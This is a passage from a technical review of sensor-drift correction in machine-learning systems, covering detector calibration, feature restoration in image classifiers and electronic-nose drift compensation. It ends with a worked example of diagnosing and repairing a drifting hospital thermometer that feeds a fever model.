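Ali and colleagues first tested this on a toy tracker with three planes, each recording where a simulated particle crossed it. They shifted the second plane by 0.01 and searched for a single number that would undo the shift. The error stayed below 0.001 at low and moderate noise but rose quickly once the noise approached the size of the shift.

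The second test used a simulated calorimeter, a detector that measures a particle's energy by absorbing it. Ali and colleagues simulated 100,000 pions, then multiplied each cell's signal by an ageing coefficient between 0 and 1. The cells hit most often got the lowest coefficients, and every coefficient included random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01. The method had to recover a separate coefficient for each of the 256 cells in every layer.

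It recovered them with a typical error of 0.0176 and accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation between cells. A simpler estimate, made by dividing each cell's average signal after ageing by its average before, had a typical error of 0.0562. The simpler estimate would be exact with unlimited data from the same population, so the method is presumably more accurate because it makes better use of a limited sample.

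The method was less successful at finding how individual cells differed from the general pattern. When the random variation had a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error was about 0.047. An estimate that matched the general pattern perfectly but ignored individual variation would have been almost as accurate.

In both tests, the simulated particles came from the same population before and after the damage. If the population changes too, the method can treat that change as damage. Suppose the particles' paths in the toy tracker move sideways by 0.02 while the second plane is 0.01 out of place. The first and third planes then record positions 0.02 higher than before, and the second records positions 0.03 higher. The method can adjust only the second plane, and it brings the distributions closest together by subtracting 0.03, three times the right correction. The other two planes would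 still not match the reference, which could alert engineers to the problem, but there would be no such warning with a single thermometer.

*Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics* (Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler, 2022) shows that this weakness also affects calibrations that use optimal transport to match simulated detector output to real data. The correction depends on the distribution of true values in the sample used to derive it, so it is biased for a population with a different distribution. Gambhir and colleagues knew of no calibration that matches simulation to data without this bias, and urged other physicists to find one or prove it impossible.

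The bias can be large. If patients become 0.5 °C cooler and the thermometer is accurate, matching adds 0.5 °C to every reading. The fever model then predicts fever in 13 per cent of patients when only 3 per cent have one. Ali and colleagues recommend their method as a complement to established calibration. Physical reference signals would show whether the thermometer or the patients had changed, which the method cannot determine.

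### Restoring a network's internal features

Matching the distributions of a network's internal features can also correct for drift. Eastwood and colleagues store a histogram of each feature and each class score before deployment. When the measuring system changes, they keep the final classifier fixed and adjust the feature extractor until the new histograms match the stored ones. They start with the earliest layers, because adjusting those is often enough to correct for changes in brightness or blur.

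In a test on handwritten characters, a network's accuracy fell from 89.4 per cent on clean images to an average of 29.5 per cent on distorted ones. Restoring the features raised it to 86.1 per cent, with an expected calibration error of 4.7 percentage points. Among methods that work by making predictions more confident, the most accurate reached 80.0 per cent, with a calibration error of 19.7 points.

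Eastwood and colleagues also tested real changes of equipment, using tissue images from four hospitals that had not supplied training data. Restoring the features raised accuracy from 55.8 to 89.7 per cent. Training the network on its own predictions did slightly better, at 90.6 per cent, when more than 15,000 examples per class were available. With 50 examples per class, it reached 83.6 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent for restoring the features.

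These results make a good case for feature matching after a change of scanner or camera, but a hospital may not get results this good. Eastwood and colleagues used labelled examples from the changed setting to choose between versions of their models, and they acknowledge that such labels are rarely available in practice. Matching each feature separately doesn't guarantee that combinations of features match. If a new hospital sends more images with tumours, the method will treat some of that real difference as distortion.

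### Compensation methods for electronic noses

An electronic nose identifies gases from the combined response of several sensors. The many methods of compensating for its drift differ in how much they can learn from later measurements before they are tested.

In *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the ten-batch gas dataset. For each of batches 3 to 10, they trained a network on labelled measurements from batches 1 and 2 together with all the unlabelled measurements from that later batch, then tested it on the same later batch.

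The method matches distributions one gas at a time, using the network's own predictions to guess which gas each unlabelled measurement belongs to. This makes it less sensitive to changes in the mix of gases, which varies widely between batches. However, wrong guesses could lead it to match one gas's distribution to another's. Accuracy averaged 83.2 per cent, weighted by batch size, and ranged from 99.1 per cent in batch 3 to 66.8 per cent in batch 10.

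In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used their own eight-sensor device to distinguish carbon monoxide, hydrogen and a mixture of the two. Accuracy averaged 94.0 per cent on batches recorded nine and 18 months after the last labelled batch.

Both scores may be optimistic, because the settings differed for each target batch. On the ten-batch dataset, for example, the learning rate ranged from 0.00075 to 0.009. The network never trained on the target batch's labels, but if the settings were chosen by accuracy on that batch, the scores still depend on labels that an engineer in the field would not have.

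A few real labels can sometimes help more than a whole unlabelled batch. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an older method that used a few labelled measurements from the target batch averaged only 74.3 per cent, but it reached 87.0 per cent on batch 9, compared with 71.1 per cent for their own method.

The automated system by Schaller and colleagues, described earlier, had a harder task because it received no data from the later batches before the test. Random forests supplied 85 per cent of the weight in its final combination of models. Removing the automatic choice of preprocessing lowered its F1 score from 0.76 to 0.61, while using only the best single model lowered it to 0.68, so the choice of preprocessing mattered more than combining models. Schaller and colleagues also tested a second set-up in which models learn from each new batch as it arrives. The scores from that set-up measure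 the performance of periodic retraining, not of a frozen model.

In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) update their system after every measurement. A network of simulated neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, adapts the features and passes them to a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed internal connections and a trainable output layer. The system uses the highest-scoring class as the label for the next update, so it needs no true labels after the initial training.

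In their simulations, the system first trained on ten stages of data, then adapted through 40 more. It stayed more accurate than versions without the feature network or without continued learning. This held for gradual drift, random drift, abrupt changes and failing sensors. A reservoir enlarged to the same total number of neurons also did worse, so the improvement didn't come from size alone.

However, the system updates itself on each measurement before giving its answer, so the scores measure accuracy after adaptation. Every stage also contains one sample of each of five odours. In the field, one gas might be present for weeks, and a system that learns from its own answers might then adapt badly. For the ten-batch dataset, Dong and colleagues report only the gas that each method identified best, which is little evidence of accuracy across all six gases.

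| Method | Labelled data used | Later data seen before answering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaller and colleagues, frozen test | Batches 1–5 | None | F1 of 0.76 on batches 6–10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batches 1–2 | The entire test batch, unlabelled | 83.2% accuracy on batches 3–10 |
| Dong and colleagues, simulations | Stages 1–10 | Each measurement, unlabelled | Higher accuracy than reduced versions |
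| Dong and colleagues, ten-batch data | Early batches | Later measurements, unlabelled | Best gas only |

Only the first row describes a frozen model. The other methods could be useful, but their scores can't show that they would beat a frozen model under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues' method has to wait for a whole batch before it can identify the first gas in it, which would be too slow for a leak alarm. Using later data is common in this field. Of the 22 earlier methods that Dong and colleagues list, 14 train on unlabelled data. A fairer test would fix all settings in advance and require the system to give an answer for each measurement before learning from it.

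### Working through one alarm

Suppose a monitor shows that the average reading from a hospital thermometer has fallen from 37.2 to 36.7 °C since engineers trained the fever model. The model is still in use, but nobody knows yet whether the thermometer or the patients have changed.

The hospital can still use most of the model's predictions while it investigates. Suppose a nurse examines any patient with at least a 10 per cent chance of fever. That threshold is a reading of about 37.8 °C if the thermometer is accurate, or about 37.3 °C if it reads 0.5 °C low. Readings below both thresholds or above both lead to the same action either way. About one patient in seven has a reading in between, and for these patients the system should withhold its prediction and prompt staff to measure again with another instrument.

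This range assumes that the thermometer accounts for between none and all of the fall. If a real rise in temperatures could be hiding a larger fault, the range should extend lower. The hospital should withhold all predictions if it can't put a limit on the error, or if a machine acts on them automatically and a mistake could cause serious harm. Staff then need another way to check for fever, because withholding a prediction also has risks.

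The data pipeline is the easiest thing to check. Engineers should look for changed units, missing values, software updates and a different mix of wards or devices. If several thermometers shifted on the same day, the cause is more likely to be a software change than ageing. In that case, engineers should fix the software and reprocess the affected records before they consider changing the model.

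If the pipeline is sound, a technician tests the thermometer in baths held at 37 and 40 °C, taking 100 readings in each. Suppose the averages are 36.6 and 39.6 °C, and the thermometer read both baths correctly when the model was trained. It now has an offset of −0.4 °C and no noticeable gain error. With noise of 0.2 °C per reading, the standard error of each average is 0.02 °C. This offset accounts for 0.4 °C of the fall, and the remaining 0.1 °C probably comes from the patients.

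The next table shows what each correction would do if the patients really are 0.1 °C cooler, in which case their true fever rate is 9.9 per cent.

| Correction | Mean predicted chance of fever |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Add 0.4 °C, from the bath test | 10.1% |
| Add 0.5 °C, by matching the old distribution | 12.7% |

A calibration bath doesn't reproduce everything that happens on a ward, so the team should also measure a random sample of patients with an independent, accurate probe. If it measured only patients the model had flagged, it wouldn't find the fevers that the model missed.

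With 200 patients, the observed fever rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to reject the uncorrected model but too large to choose between corrections of 0.4 and 0.5 °C. The paired temperatures are much more informative, because their average difference has a standard error of about 0.014 °C if the probe's own noise is negligible. Engineers should therefore keep the probe's readings as well as the yes-or-no fever labels.

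If the sample confirms the bath test, the best repair is to recalibrate the thermometer or add 0.4 °C to its readings. The model can stay as it is. Different findings would call for different repairs:

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Sensor sound, predictions agree with outcomes | Keep the model |
| Sensor sound, old relation holds, but the model fits newly common inputs poorly | Refit with reweighted old data |
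| Sensor sound, relation of outcome to input changed | Retrain on new, independent labels |
| Sensor faulty and impossible to test directly | Correct it using anchor observations, or retrain on independent labels |

Satellites are an example of the last case, and variational bias correction is one way to estimate their corrections. Drift-aligned regularisation can make the next version of a model less sensitive to a known direction of drift, but it doesn't correct readings that have already drifted. The team should check whichever repair it chooses on patients whose data it didn't use to work out the repair.

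The team then records a new reference from corrected readings and stores it alongside the original. The record should include the bath results, the date of the correction, and a note that thermometer error accounted for 0.4 °C of the difference and that the other 0.1 °C appears to be real.

The offset probably grew over several months, so adding 0.4 °C to every reading stored before the repair would overcorrect the early ones. Engineers can estimate the offset at each date if they have earlier calibration tests, or leave the doubtful period out of future training data. They should also keep the uncorrected readings alongside the corrected ones. If a technician later recalibrates the thermometer, the team must remove the software correction at the same time, or every new reading will be 0.4 °C too high.
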